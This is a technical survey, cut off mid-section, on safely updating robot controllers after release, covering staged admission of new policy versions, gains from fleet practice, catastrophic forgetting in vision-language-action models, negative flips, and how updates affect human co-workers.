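# Safe Continual Updates for Long-Lived Robot Controllers

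## How robot controllers change after release

A robot controller is the software that turns a robot's sensor readings and its task into motion commands. For much of the history of industrial robotics, engineers wrote a controller for one job in one place and then left it unchanged. Manufacturers now update many robots over years of service, sending them retrained skills, new neural networks and changed code.

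Each new version of a controller may do the work better, but it may also lose an ability, move less predictably or break a safeguard that engineers built around the old version. A regression is anything a new version does worse than the version it replaces. Checks can keep regressions off the robot, but they take time and sometimes reject good versions, so the practical problem is how much of the improvement still reaches the robot.

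### The parts of a controller

Suppose a warehouse robot has to move a box from a shelf to a cart. Its perception software converts camera images and depth readings into facts such as where the box is and how far away the shelf is. A planner splits the task into steps: drive to the shelf, grasp the box, drive to the cart, put the box down. Each step calls a skill, which is software that performs one kind of action. A low-level control loop compares each joint's measured position with its intended position and corrects the motor commands, typically hundreds or thousands of times a second.

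Engineers used to write every layer of a robot's controller by hand. Machine learning is now used in all of them, though unevenly. A learned controller, or a learned part of one, that maps observations to actions is called a policy. Neural networks do much of the perception, language models do some of the planning, and many skills are learned. Whole-body balance is now partly learned too. The Korea Times' *Boston Dynamics' Atlas robot pulls off 360-degree spinning jump on wheels* (2026) describes a wheeled version of the humanoid Atlas. Boston Dynamics' engineers trained its movements with reinforcement learning, in which a program improves through repeated attempts and feedback, and transferred the result from simulation to the physical robot. Andy Wu, a controls engineer on the project, was "pleasantly surprised" that training had found a way to roll on the wheels during a sideways dash.

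The wheeled Atlas is a research platform that the company does not plan to sell, so it is weak evidence about products. Wu's surprise is still relevant to updates, because the people who train a policy do not specify its movements and cannot fully know them until they watch the policy run. Limits on force and speed therefore usually stay in ordinary code outside the policy. A safety envelope is a set of such limits that applies whichever version of the policy is running.

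### Where new versions come from

The incumbent is the version that controls the robot, and a candidate is a version that exists but does not yet control it. *Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) names four ways to produce a candidate: reinforcement learning, imitation learning, code written by a language model, and manual revision. It separates producing a candidate from admitting it, which means deciding whether it may run on the robot. A candidate with a higher success rate than the incumbent may still need permissions the incumbent did not, or may break the robot's procedure for recovering from failure.

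Manufacturers' announcements suggest a slightly longer list of ways that controllers change after release. The most direct is retraining on field data, in which the manufacturer adds sensor records from robots in service to the training data and trains the network again. Boston Dynamics does this with AIVI-Learning, a service that inspects industrial sites using images from its four-legged robot Spot. Customers must share their data, which the company uses to train and improve the models.

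In imitation learning, a person performs the task or steers the robot through it, and training adjusts the policy until it reproduces the demonstrated movements. Boston Dynamics' employees teach Atlas with virtual-reality headsets and motion-capture suits, according to The Decoder's *Boston Dynamics unveils production Atlas designed for warehouses and factory floors*. New demonstrations, such as demonstrations of a part the robot has not handled before, lead to a new version of the policy.

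Many companies also adapt a general model, a large network trained on broad data, to their robot. When they move to a new checkpoint (a saved copy of a network's weights), everything that depends on the model may change at once. In January, 1X (2026) announced such an update for its home robot NEO. The update is a video model that draws on internet-scale video and that 1X fine-tuned on robot data. Boston Dynamics switched to an outside model, building Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 into AIVI-Learning. A manufacturer that uses another company's model has little control over how it changes from one checkpoint to the next.

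Controllers also change when their code is edited. Engineers still write most of these edits, but that may change. TechRadar's *Unitree says its 'self-evolving robots' are the next big leap for humanoids* reports that the Chinese manufacturer Unitree is developing an AI system that would let its humanoids improve without input from engineers. If the system works, the number of candidate updates will depend much less on how many engineers a company employs.

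Even a changed default setting can cause errors in a customer's program. In version 1.1.0 of the development kit for its X2 humanoid, AgiBot turned off by default the step that aligns the depth camera's image with the colour image (*Changelog*, 2026). Programs still receive both images, but one that finds a cup in the colour image and then looks up its distance at the same pixel of the depth image may now read the distance of some other point.

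Ways of updating a controller differ in how much they change it. In *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) distinguish edits to a system's prompts, tools or stored context from retraining. Edits can change behaviour without changing the weights, and a person can read what changed. Retraining alters the weights, and after a few rounds an engineer may no longer be able to tell which change caused which behaviour.

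### How often robots receive updates

AgiBot published six releases for the X2 kit between 6 November 2025 and 11 May 2026, spaced five days to ten weeks apart. Besides adding features, AgiBot removed posture control in the first release, locked the joint that tilts the head in the third, and withdrew a stream of three-dimensional depth data in the fifth. Customers had to rewrite parts of their own programs, for instance when motion modes changed from numbers to text labels. The first four releases were marked as beta, so the pace partly reflects a young product.

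Spot is a more mature robot, and its updates arrive through numbered software releases and through the cloud. Version 5.1 of the software for Spot and for Orbit, the program customers use to manage their robots, came out in January 2026 (The Robot Report, 2026). It added a behaviour for passing through automatic doors. By then 18 beta customers had been using it, and their robots had opened 2,500 doors, according to Boston Dynamics' *A new perspective for facilities inspection*. Boston Dynamics updates the AIVI-Learning models continuously on its own servers, and customers neither install anything nor schedule downtime. On 8 April 2026 the Gemini-based model went live for every customer enrolled in the service.

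The cloud models read gauges, count pallets and look for spills. They do not control Spot's legs, and nothing in the announcement implies that Boston Dynamics also silently replaces motion software. However, since version 5.1, Spot can pause, redirect or end a mission based on what its cameras detect. If a perception model informs such a decision, replacing that model can change where the robot goes.

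Consumer robots also receive updates that change how they move. A hotfix of 24 January 2026 for the LUBA 3 AWD robot mower, listed in Mammotion's *Release Log* (2026), changed obstacle recognition and corrected three movement faults: the front of the machine swayed, it left channels too fast, and in some situations it strayed over the boundary while cutting along it. Mammotion describes the whole hotfix in four lines and promises better obstacle recognition without giving a figure or listing the obstacles. Apart from Boston Dynamics' count of doors, the three companies' announcements include no test results, so an outsider cannot judge from them how thoroughly anyone checked the new versions.

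### Skill modules and end-to-end policies

How engineers divide a controller determines what an update can disturb. In a modular design, each kind of task has its own skill module, a part of the controller with its own version number. At the other extreme, an end-to-end policy is a single network that takes in camera images and an instruction and outputs motion commands. Google's robotics models RT-1 and RT-2 are well-known examples of end-to-end policies.

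The argument for modules is mostly about maintenance. A robot in service has many abilities, which need updating at different times. In their work on skill modules, Qin and colleagues give three examples: a grasping model needs retraining when a new gripper arrives, a navigation system when someone remaps the site, and an inspection routine when the customer adds a class of defect. With modules, engineers can retrain the grasping model without changing the weights of the other two. If the planner also stays fixed and the robot then behaves differently, they can look first at the changed module. In an end-to-end policy, tasks share weights, so training that improves the grasp can also change how the robot drives.

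Using separate modules did not make a robot better at its task in a test by Qin and colleagues. On a simulated manipulation task, they compared a single policy with four separately trained policies that took turns, giving both arrangements the same total amount of training. Among episodes in which the robot reached the goal position, the single policy still held that position at the end in 73.4%, compared with 2.3% for the rotating four. Each arrangement ran with four seeds (the numbers that start a program's random choices), and every run of the single policy beat every run of the rotation. The exact p-value was 0.029, about the lowest possible when comparing four runs with four.

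Each of the four modules in that experiment had learned the whole task, rather than specialising in reaching, grasping or lifting, and a step counter passed control from one to the next whether or not the task was at a suitable point. After the researchers restored a rule that ended a module's turn when the task met a set condition, the robot held the goal position more often on every seed. The experiment therefore shows the harm of a bad handover but provides little evidence about a sensible division of labour. It also shows that modules are not fully independent. Each starts from the situation the previous one leaves, so a retrained grasp that holds the box at a new angle may spoil a placing skill that nobody changed.

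### Why the methods of web services do not carry over

Companies that run websites release new versions constantly and have good tools for doing so safely. In a canary release, a small share of users gets the new version first. Failed requests can be retried, automated tests compare the program's output with the correct answer, and operators return to the old version if problems appear. Robot engineers use the same terms, but several assumptions behind these tools do not hold for physical machines.

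A data centre can run the old and new versions side by side on different computers and divide the traffic between them, but two versions cannot both drive a robot arm's single set of motors. A single robot can still do a shadow run, in which the new version receives the robot's live inputs and sends its commands to a simulator or a log while the old version keeps control. A shadow run cannot show for certain how a real box would have responded to the new version's commands, because the new version never touched it. An operator with many robots can give the new version to a few of them first, which provides some of the benefit of a canary release, although two robots at different sites never face quite the same work.

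Another difficulty is that a robot's failed action can change its surroundings, so a second attempt may not start under the same conditions. If a web page fails to load, a browser can request it again because the second request starts from the same place as the first. AgiBot advises programmers of the X2 to build in retransmission for messages between the robot's computers, which works for the same reason. But retransmission can't undo a physical event such as dropping a glass, and a person may be standing nearby when the robot tries again. Rollback, which means restoring an earlier version after a newer one has been installed, has the same limit because it restores only the software.

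Engineers also lack a readable account of what they are about to install. AgiBot's changelog lists the functions it removes, but a retrained skill "carries no changelog", as Qin and colleagues put it. The old and new networks differ in a great many numbers, and an engineer who compares them learns almost nothing about which movements have changed. Ordinary software updates can also cause unexpected failures. Qin and colleagues cite research on software libraries in which about a third of releases broke programs that relied on them, whether or not the version label indicated compatibility. But a programmer who suspects such a break can read the code and find it.

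The remaining way to check an update is to run trials. A conventional function gives the same output for the same input, so a test can settle whether the output is right. A learned policy succeeds only some of the time, so engineers have to estimate its success rate. For example, the humanoid manufacturer Figure said that robots running its Helix 2.5 system completed 56% of household tasks in 30 unfamiliar homes, compared with 9% for a model without the company's dataset of human behaviour, as Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports. A gap that wide is hard to attribute to chance, but most updates bring smaller changes, which are difficult to detect. A robot with a true success rate of 70% will ordinarily score anywhere from about 57% to 83% in 50 independent trials, so an update that is five points worse than the current policy can easily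 score higher.

### Three ways to handle a new version

In static deployment, the simplest option, the manufacturer leaves the released version unchanged for the robot's service life. This avoids regressions caused by updates, but it also means the robot can't be improved through them.

Immediate replacement, which Qin and colleagues call naive upgrade, means installing every candidate as soon as it exists. Its speed is more attractive the more robots there are to update. In its announcement of the product version of Atlas, Boston Dynamics advertises that once one robot has learned a task, the whole fleet can have it immediately. A fault in what that robot learned could spread to the rest of the fleet just as quickly.

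Under staged admission, a candidate takes control only after a series of checks, and monitoring continues afterwards. The same researchers call this governed upgrade. In their design, the candidate first passes compatibility checks on its interface, its permissions, its behaviour and the robot's ability to recover if it fails. It then runs in an isolated test environment and in a shadow run. Before activation, it must pass a promotion gate, the test that determines whether it replaces the incumbent. Rollback remains available after activation.

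Few manufacturers are likely to follow any of the three in pure form. Boston Dynamics' door-opening behaviour went through a beta stage, which goes beyond immediate replacement. Qin and colleagues also describe an intermediate practice, offline-only validation, in which engineers test a candidate once before release and do not monitor it afterwards. A regression that appears only on the customer's floor would pass that test, and the customer would probably be the first to notice it.

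## Why a controller that is never updated stops improving

A controller whose code and network weights stay fixed always handles a given situation in the same way. Its success rate stays where it was at release if the robot and its work do not change, and usually falls if either does. The disadvantage of never updating the controller therefore depends on how much better a later version could be and how quickly the released version's success rate falls. Since late 2025 several groups have measured the possible improvement on real robots, but good measurements of the decline are much harder to find.

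The three-way upgrade experiment by Qin and colleagues does not help answer either question. Its static condition keeps the first version throughout, so the design ruled out improvement from the start. The lack of progress in that condition illustrates saturation but is not evidence for it.

### The ceiling set by training

Many policies are first trained to imitate human demonstrations. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, a study by the company Physical Intelligence, point out that such a policy can at best match the demonstrations it copies. Its errors also compound. A slightly misjudged movement takes the gripper to a position that no demonstrator reached. The policy has little relevant training data for that position, so its next movement is likely to be worse.

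Small failure rates matter more in long tasks. Suppose a robot packs a phone box in six stages, inserting the manual, cable, charger, case and phone, then closing the lid. If each stage works 96% of the time and the stages are independent, the robot finishes only 78% of boxes. To finish 98%, it needs a success rate of about 99.7% at every stage. Real stages are not independent, since a badly placed manual can obstruct the phone, but the calculation shows how a policy can look reliable in any single movement and still fail more than a fifth of its tasks.

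A policy can improve more from a few hours of practice with human corrections than from many more hours of demonstrations. In *SOP* (2026), a study by AgiBot, 80 hours of new demonstrations raised the success rate of a policy trained on half of the company's robot data from 57.6% to 61.2%. Three hours of practice on real robots, with people taking over when the policy was about to fail, raised it from 57.1% to 80.0%. Several robots practiced in parallel during those three hours, but even ten robots would have produced only 30 robot-hours. Practice probably helped more because demonstrators cannot know in advance which mistakes a particular policy will make. The most useful training data therefore comes from running the policy, and a manufacturer that never updates its robots cannot use it.

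A controller can outperform the people who demonstrated the task, so their skill alone does not set its ceiling. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), six operators packed phone boxes by remote control and succeeded in 75.0% of attempts. On the same task, a policy trained on human demonstrations and corrections succeeded in 79.2% of attempts, and in 98.3% after practice.

### Changing surroundings and worn parts

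Mendez Mendez (2023) argues in *Embodied lifelong learning for decision making* that training a large model once wrongly assumes a robot will keep facing the same kinds of situation. People change their minds about what they want done, buy new appliances, move the furniture and take the robot to a new home, while its motors degrade.

A simple formula separates these effects. A robot's overall success rate at time $t$ is

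$$J_t = \sum_s p_t(s)\,q_t(s)$$

where $p_t(s)$ is the share of its work that consists of situation $s$, and $q_t(s)$ is the probability that it succeeds in that situation. Training determines $q$ at release, and this sets the ceiling. When the surroundings or tasks change, $p$ shifts towards situations that training covered poorly. When the body wears, $q$ itself falls, because the same command now produces a different movement.

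Suppose a kitchen robot succeeds with 95% of familiar dishes and 50% of unfamiliar ones. If a tenth of the dishes are unfamiliar, its overall success rate is 90.5%. If the household buys new crockery and half the dishes become unfamiliar, the rate drops to 72.5%, although the controller has not changed.

Mendez Mendez argues this but does not measure any decline. The nearest evidence is indirect and comes from *Learning from Fleet Experience*, which reports that training policies with human corrections on a single robot could worsen their results on three harder tasks when they were tested on other robots of the same model. The suspected cause is that training fitted the policies too closely to one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits. Robots of the same model also differ in calibration and hardware. If a policy can perform worse on a nominally identical robot, it may well perform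 worse as its own robot ages, but that is an inference.

The decline seems small over short periods. In *SOP*, robots folded laundry and assembled boxes for more than 36 hours without getting worse, but the robots discussed here stay in service for years.

A new policy is also not the right fix for every worn part. During one working day with 96 robots, *Learning from Fleet Experience* recorded nine incidents that began with a fault in a robot's chassis, joints, battery or sensors. A technician has to repair a failed joint whatever software the robot runs. Recalibration may be enough for milder wear, and the low-level control loop already corrects some of the error.

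### What robots gained from practice

In 2023, Google researchers described a fleet of mobile robots that learned by reinforcement learning while sorting waste in office buildings. *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts that project among systems built for a single task. The newer studies start from a large end-to-end policy that has already learned many tasks, then improve it on real robots.

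Physical Intelligence's method, RECAP, works in rounds. Robots attempt a task, and people mark each attempt as a success or a failure. A separate network, the value function, learns to predict how many steps remain until success. Suppose it predicts 200 remaining steps, and 50 steps later it predicts 120. The robot made 80 steps of progress in 50 steps, so its actions were 30 steps better than expected. Training labels actions as good or poor according to this difference, called the advantage, and the policy learns to produce the kind of action that matches the label it is given. In use, the policy is always given the "good" label. This lets it learn from failed attempts without copying them.

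Amin and colleagues tested the method on laundry, espresso making and box assembly. For T-shirts and shorts, four robots made 300 attempts in each of two rounds, with no human corrections. Each round took at most 17 robot-hours if no attempt ran past the 200-second limit. The number of garments folded correctly per hour rose by 50%. On the harder laundry and espresso tasks, practice more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate, compared with the same policy trained only on demonstrations.

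AgiBot's *SOP* updated its robots within minutes instead of in separate rounds. Ten two-armed robots sent data from their attempts to a central computer, which trained one shared policy and returned new weights every 25 training steps. Each robot switched to the new weights at a safe point, such as between attempts. After three hours, the policy succeeded in 94% of grocery-restocking trials, 96% of laundry trials and 98% of box-assembly trials. Learning was faster with more robots. On grocery restocking, one robot needed 174 minutes to reach 80% success, while four robots needed 72.

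Wang and colleagues, most of whom work at AgiBot, ran 16 robots on eight tasks for four hours, about 60 robot-hours in all. Their policy's average score was 0.76 after training on demonstrations, 0.88 after reinforcement learning on stored data, and 0.95 after practice on the fleet. The last figure is not quite a success rate, because on the four long tasks, such as brewing tea and mixing a cocktail, graders scored each step separately and gave half marks for a step that needed a second try.

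*Learning from Fleet Experience* reports the largest of the four experiments, in which 96 robots made 9,834 attempts at phone packaging over 660 robot-hours. People marked outcomes, watched for danger and reset the table, but never showed the robots what to do. When an attempt failed, the software took up to three seconds of images and joint positions from just before the end and searched the fleet's successful attempts for the most similar moments. Training then gave extra weight to what the successful robots had done at those moments. On two robots that had contributed no data, failures fell from 25 in 120 trials to 2, a difference too large to be plausibly explained by chance.

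The four studies used real robots, but under easy conditions. In most of this work, operators reset the scene between attempts, which nobody would do in a customer's kitchen. Three of the studies also used robots from the same manufacturer, AgiBot.

### Updating or simply more data

None of the four studies ran a frozen copy of the policy alongside the learning one throughout. Each compared the improved policy with earlier versions or with other training methods. This is a minor weakness for runs of a few hours, since the room and the robots probably changed little. The gains therefore measure how much practice raises the performance a policy can reach. Measuring decline would require leaving a frozen policy in service for months and testing it regularly.

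Separating the effect of repeated updating from the effect of the extra data is harder. A manufacturer could leave the old version on its robots, collect the same experience, retrain once and ship the result. If that release performed as well as a repeatedly updated controller, the only benefit of frequent updates would have been getting the improvements sooner.

In every round, Physical Intelligence's procedure goes back to the original pretrained checkpoint and trains on all the data collected so far, so the final policy comes from one training run that a company could have shipped as a single release. The intermediate policy still mattered because it controlled the robots in the second round and determined which situations they reached. Amin and colleagues report that a single round was often enough for a large improvement.

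The AgiBot studies leave the question more open. *SOP* tested the same two training methods with and without continuous updating. Both did substantially better with it, but the paper does not state that the runs with and without updating received equal amounts of data. Wang and colleagues' main comparison does not include a policy retrained once on the same 60 robot-hours.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* compared continuous learning with a single offline round of RECAP on data from several robots. Averaged over five tasks, the offline round raised success from 81.0% to about 86%, while continuous learning reached 97.3%. However, the two methods used different algorithms, and the offline one also had human corrections to learn from, so the difference can't be attributed to updating alone. A smaller test with 16 robots varied only how often the robots received new weights. Success was 86.7%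 with an update every 500 training steps, 80.0% with one every 1,500, and 75.0% with one every 100. With 120 trials per setting, the gap between 86.7% and 80.0% could easily be due to chance.

The case for using field data is therefore strong. Using it continuously, rather than in a single later release, is plausibly better but unproven. A controller that is never updated can't benefit from field data in either way, because both require an update.

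### Continued training can stall too

Updating does not guarantee steady improvement. In the T-shirt task, Physical Intelligence's policy passed 90% success after one round of updates, and the second round mainly made it faster. In box assembly, the number of boxes per hour fell after the first round, then doubled.

More experience can make a policy worse if training uses it badly. *Learning from Fleet Experience* reports a test with 16 robots on phone packaging that switched off the search for moments similar to failures and trained evenly on all successful attempts. The policy fell from 79.2% to 64.2%. With eight robots, the full method also ended below its starting point on phone packaging and on assembling a stool. The paper suggests that a small fleet's successes do not cover enough of the situations in which the policy fails. With training from human corrections, performance levelled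 off on two tasks as the fleet grew and got worse on a third, perhaps because a few operators cannot watch many robots at once.

The starting policy also limits the result. *SOP* gave the same kind of practice to policies pretrained on an eighth, a half and all of a 160-hour dataset, and those with more pretraining performed better afterward. Practice seems to refine the skills a policy already has. At some point a manufacturer may gain more from a new base model than from further practice with the old one.

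Very long training can also reduce a network's ability to learn anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. It differs from forgetting, in which a network loses old tasks as it learns new ones. Dohare and colleagues (2024) trained networks on long sequences of tasks with standard methods and found that the networks learned later tasks less and less well, until they did no better than a shallow network. This happens partly because some units go dead. A common type of unit outputs zero whenever its input is negative. If training makes such a unit output zero for every example, the correction signal through it is also zero, so ordinary training cannot revive it. Dohare and colleagues kept their networks able to learn by continually resetting a small number of little-used units to new random weights.

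It is unclear how much this matters for robots. The continuous runs described above lasted between three and eight hours, which is far too short to tell. Physical Intelligence probably avoids the problem by restarting from the pretrained checkpoint each round, although Amin and colleagues adopted this practice to stop the policy from drifting over several rounds. Each round then has to repeat the training on all earlier data.

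### When to leave a controller alone

A fixed controller is most attractive when it already does its job nearly perfectly and the job does not change. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, the starting policy for arranging flowers failed in 2 of 120 trials, and after practice with 16 robots it failed in 1. That difference is too small to show whether the new version was better.

The choice depends on how much harm a bad update would do. Suppose a good update prevents one failure in every 120 tasks and a bad one adds ten. If $q$ is the probability that an update is bad, installing it reduces failures on average only when $1 - q > 10q$, so $q$ has to be below about 9%. On phone charging, practice removed 45 failures in 120. If a bad update still adds ten, installing it reduces failures on average as long as $q$ is below about 80%. These limits apply only if all failures are equally serious.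 If a bad update could injure someone, the acceptable risk would be far lower in both cases.

An operator with only a handful of robots may do better to keep a well-tested version and wait for a release that someone else has trained and checked on a larger fleet. A small fleet collects little experience, and the eight-robot results suggest that training on too little can do harm. The operator also has few trials in which to detect a regression.

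The argument for leaving a controller alone weakens as the robot and its surroundings change. A fixed controller does not adjust to new furniture or a worn gearbox, and a version that was safe in a warehouse last year may not be safe there now. The operator therefore still has to test the robot from time to time.

Not every part of a controller needs to be updated equally often. Mendez Mendez proposes that people write safety-critical modules such as obstacle avoidance. Engineers could leave those modules unchanged for years while updating the learned skills many times.

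## What a new version can lose

A new version of a controller can succeed more often than the old one and still fail at jobs the old one did reliably. Suppose engineers test two versions of a warehouse robot's controller on the same 100 boxes. The old version moves 80 to the cart and the new version moves 84.

| | New version succeeds | New version fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version succeeds | 73 | 7 | 80 |
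| Old version fails | 11 | 9 | 20 |
| Total | 84 | 16 | 100 |

With the new version, the robot moves four more boxes than before. It can now move 11 that it previously couldn't, but it can no longer move 7 that it could. These losses make up nearly half of the new version's 16 failures. If those seven boxes are the fragile ones, the customer may prefer the old version.

### Negative flips

Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, call a case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong a negative flip. The negative flip rate is the share of such cases among all $N$ test cases:

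$$\text{NFR} = \frac{\text{cases where the old version succeeds and the new one fails}}{N}$$

The negative flip rate in the table is 7%. The Amazon researchers measured this rate in image classifiers. They trained the same network twice on the same data, changing only the random starting weights. Both copies classified 78.3% of the test images correctly, but they differed on 10.4% of the images. If those differences split evenly, replacing one copy with the other adds new errors on 5.2% of images without improving accuracy. Even moving from AlexNet, an early network, to the far more accurate ResNet-152 gave a negative flip rate of 3%.

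Training can reduce negative flips directly. Yan and colleagues added a penalty that grows as the new network's output moves away from the old network's, with extra weight on images the old network had classified correctly. When they retrained a smaller network with this penalty, the negative flip rate fell from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the overall error rate rose only from 30.29% to 30.47%. Giving those images more weight in ordinary training reduced the negative flip rate much less, and on a second dataset it raised the rate.

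*Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) extends the idea to robustness. An update can also make a model vulnerable to manipulated inputs that the old model resisted.

Negative flips are harder to count with a robot, because it may move a box on one attempt and drop it on the next. Suppose a version has an 80% chance of success with every box. If engineers tested the same version twice on 100 boxes, about 16 boxes would go from success to failure by chance, since $0.8 \times 0.2 \times 100 = 16$. Seven apparent losses from single attempts therefore prove very little. Engineers would have to repeat each case several times with both versions, but they can't put a real box back in exactly the same position.

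### Forgetting during fine-tuning

A more systematic loss can come from fine-tuning, which means training an existing network further on new data. This can destroy skills the network already had, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. If engineers fine-tune a policy on towel folding, training adjusts its weights to reduce errors with towels. Many of those weights also help it hang cups. The training objective doesn't penalise getting worse at hanging cups, because the new data contains no examples of it.

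Recent work on forgetting concentrates on vision-language-action (VLA) models. Engineers build these policies by taking models trained on images and text and training them to output robot movements. In *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026) measured forgetting on real robot arms. They trained π0.5, a VLA model from Physical Intelligence, on five one-armed tasks in order, with 500 human demonstrations of each. They scored partial progress on a scale from 0 to 100.

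| Task, in training order | Separate policy for each task | One policy, trained in sequence | One policy, in sequence with replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack bowls | 100.0 | 20.0 | 100.0 |
| Hang cup | 97.5 | 0.0 | 95.0 |
| Press button | 100.0 | 20.0 | 100.0 |
| Fold towel | 52.0 | 32.0 | 96.0 |
| Push box | 85.0 | 85.0 | 95.0 |
| Average | 86.9 | 31.4 | 97.2 |

After training on five two-armed tasks in sequence, the policy could do the last task well but had lost most of the other four. Its average across the five tasks was 38.3, compared with 88.0 for separate policies.

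The last column shows the effect of experience replay, in which training mixes stored examples of earlier tasks with the new ones. About one training step in five used old examples. By the time the policy learned to push the box, the store held only 25 demonstrations of each earlier task. That was enough to prevent the loss, and the average on the two-armed tasks also rose to 97.2.

When only one training step in twenty replayed old examples, performance on earlier tasks fell by about 21 points on average. Replaying them in half the steps improved performance on earlier tasks, but the policy learned new tasks less well. Zhu and colleagues also tried alternating between one-armed and two-armed tasks. The usual amount of replay no longer protected the two-armed skills, probably because training on a one-armed task taught the policy to keep the other arm still. They had to increase replay and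 draw two-armed examples twice as often.

A seemingly minor conversion step can also do damage. A policy outputs numbers on a standard scale, and other software converts them into movements using the range of motion in the training data. If engineers recalculate that range for each new task, the same output produces a different movement. Zhu and colleagues got the best results when they kept the first task's range for all later tasks.

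The experiments used a single training seed, so some of the differences between individual tasks may be due to chance. But chance is very unlikely to explain a fall from 86.9 to 31.4 along with a similar fall on the two-armed tasks.

### Studies that find less forgetting

*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion from simulation. It compares two VLA models, Pi0 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5, trained on sequences of ten tasks, with small policies that had no pretraining. With replay of about 20% of the old data, Pi0's success on earlier tasks rose by 1.6 points on average and GR00T's fell by 2.7, while the small policies lost 13 to 25 points. With 2% of the old data, the VLA models lost roughly 10 to 20 points and the small policies 40 to 50.

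The two studies agree more than their titles suggest, since both found severe forgetting without old data and little with it. Without replay, the simulated VLA models lost between 56 and 76 points on earlier tasks, close to the 69 and 81 points that Zhu and colleagues measured on real arms. These figures are only roughly comparable because the studies average the losses differently.

Zhu and colleagues give three reasons simulated tests may still understate the problem. The simulated tasks resemble one another, the models may have seen the benchmark during their original training, and some studies calculate the range of motion from all tasks in advance, which a manufacturer could not do for tasks it doesn't yet know about. In the simulation study, a copy of Pi0 that had learned from images and text but never from robot data also forgot almost nothing with 20% replay, which partly answers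 the concern about earlier exposure.

The same study found that a model can quickly relearn a skill it seems to have lost. When the researchers retrained Pi0 on a task it had forgotten, it regained its best performance in 6% to 11% of the original training steps. One of the small policies needed between 33% and 187%. Retraining used the task's full original dataset, so this kind of repair is quick only for a company that has kept the data. A manufacturer that builds on another company's model may never have had it. Physical Intelligence also has to keep its data, because it trains each round on everything collected so far.

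Reinforcement learning may also reduce forgetting, possibly because the policy learns from its own attempts, so each update changes its existing behavior less. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) reports that VLA models can learn tasks in sequence without catastrophic forgetting if training uses reinforcement learning and changes only a small set of weights. However, *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) found that reinforcement learning still caused catastrophic forgetting on a new, more varied set of image-reasoning tasks. Those models answered questions and did not control robots, so the result does not prove that robot policies forget, but it is a reason to test them on more varied tasks.

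### Faster or rougher movement

A new version can keep every skill and still move in a way its users dislike. *SmoothVLA* (2026) describes how reinforcement learning can cause this. During training, the policy tries random variations in movement and often gets a reward only for completing the task, so a jerky movement that succeeds is rewarded as much as a smooth one. Policies that copy good human demonstrations tend to move smoothly, but they cope less well with situations outside the demonstrations.

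Engineers measure roughness by jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. High jerk wears out hardware, makes it harder to estimate where the robot is, and can lower the success rate. *SmoothVLA* proposes penalizing jerk during training.

Reinforcement learning does not always make movement worse. *FORCE* (2026) used it to fine-tune a VLA model on six real tasks and raised the average success rate to 98.3%, from 45.0% for a policy that copied demonstrations. The average number of steps per task fell from 112.8 to 38.9, which the paper treats as a sign of better movement.

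That is still a large change for the people around the robot. If a robot followed exactly the same path in 38.9 steps instead of 112.8, it would move 2.9 times as fast. Its acceleration would be about 8 times as high and its jerk about 24 times, because these grow with the square and the cube of speed. Some of the reduction in steps probably came from fewer hesitations and failed attempts, so the real increase may be much smaller. To find out, engineers would need to record speed and jerk as well as success rate and step count.

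### What co-workers expect

A person who works beside a robot learns its habits, such as which boxes it tends to drop and how long it pauses before reaching. An update can make those expectations wrong. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied this problem in software that advises people on decisions. Users learn when to trust the advice and when to check it. If a new version makes different mistakes, the person and the software can perform worse together than before, even if the new version is more accurate.

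In the table of 100 boxes, suppose a worker has learned exactly which 20 the old version fails to move and steps in whenever one arrives, so that together they move all 100. After the update, the worker still watches for those 20 and moves the 9 that the robot still can't, but nobody is watching for the 7 that only the new version fails to move. The team now moves 93 boxes instead of 100, even though the robot alone has improved from 80 to 84. Real workers are less exact and would notice the new failures eventually, but the first few could be expensive or dangerous.

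Bansal and colleagues found that standard training methods did not produce compatible updates in any of three high-stakes domains. They proposed a training objective that penalises new errors, similar to the one Yan and colleagues later used for images. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) notes that making an update more compatible with users' experience generally lowers its accuracy, and tries to improve the trade-off by tailoring the update to each user. For example, a robot in one household might keep its old way of handing over a cup because that family relies on it.

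These results concern software that gives advice. They probably understate the difficulty with robots, because a co-worker also relies on the timing and path of a machine that can hit them. A robot arm that starts to reach a second earlier may be more productive but also hit someone's hand. Telling workers what has changed and running the robot slowly at first can reduce the risk, but the manufacturer may not know everything that has changed in a retrained policy.

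### Training the same controller again

A regression can also come from chance. In their study of skill modules, Qin and colleagues trained a simulated two-armed robot to insert a peg into a hole. They ran the same method with three random seeds for 20 rounds each and tested the robot on 30 attempts after every round. The best success rate was 73.3% with one seed, 23.3% with another and 70.0% with the third. In the weakest run, the success rate was below 14% in 19 of the 20 rounds.

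Testing error does not explain a gap that large, even with only 30 attempts per test. The seeds controlled only the network's starting weights and the learning algorithm's random choices. Sensor noise and object positions varied freely, so even a repeat with the same seed could have turned out differently.

A manufacturer that retrains once and gets a much worse controller therefore cannot assume that the new data caused the drop. It could train several candidates with different seeds and compare them, but this would take several times as much training. Comparing methods is just as difficult. A rival method, SkiMo, reached 46.7%, 20.0% and 33.3% on the same seeds. With only three runs of each method, an exact statistical test cannot give a p-value below 0.1, however large the difference.

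An early version of Qin and colleagues' paper, titled *Learning Without Losing Identity*, reported much steadier results. Average success on six tasks rose from 32.4% to 91.3% over 20 rounds, with a spread of only 1.4 points at the end. That spread came from 30 runs with random starting conditions, so it is a poor guide to how much repeating the training from scratch would change the result. The revised paper reports trained comparisons only for peg insertion.

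### Whether modules contain the damage

Separate modules seem a natural way to limit all these losses, because retraining one doesn't change the others' weights. Engineers can also freeze the selector, the part that decides which module is in control, so any change in behaviour after an update must start in a module.

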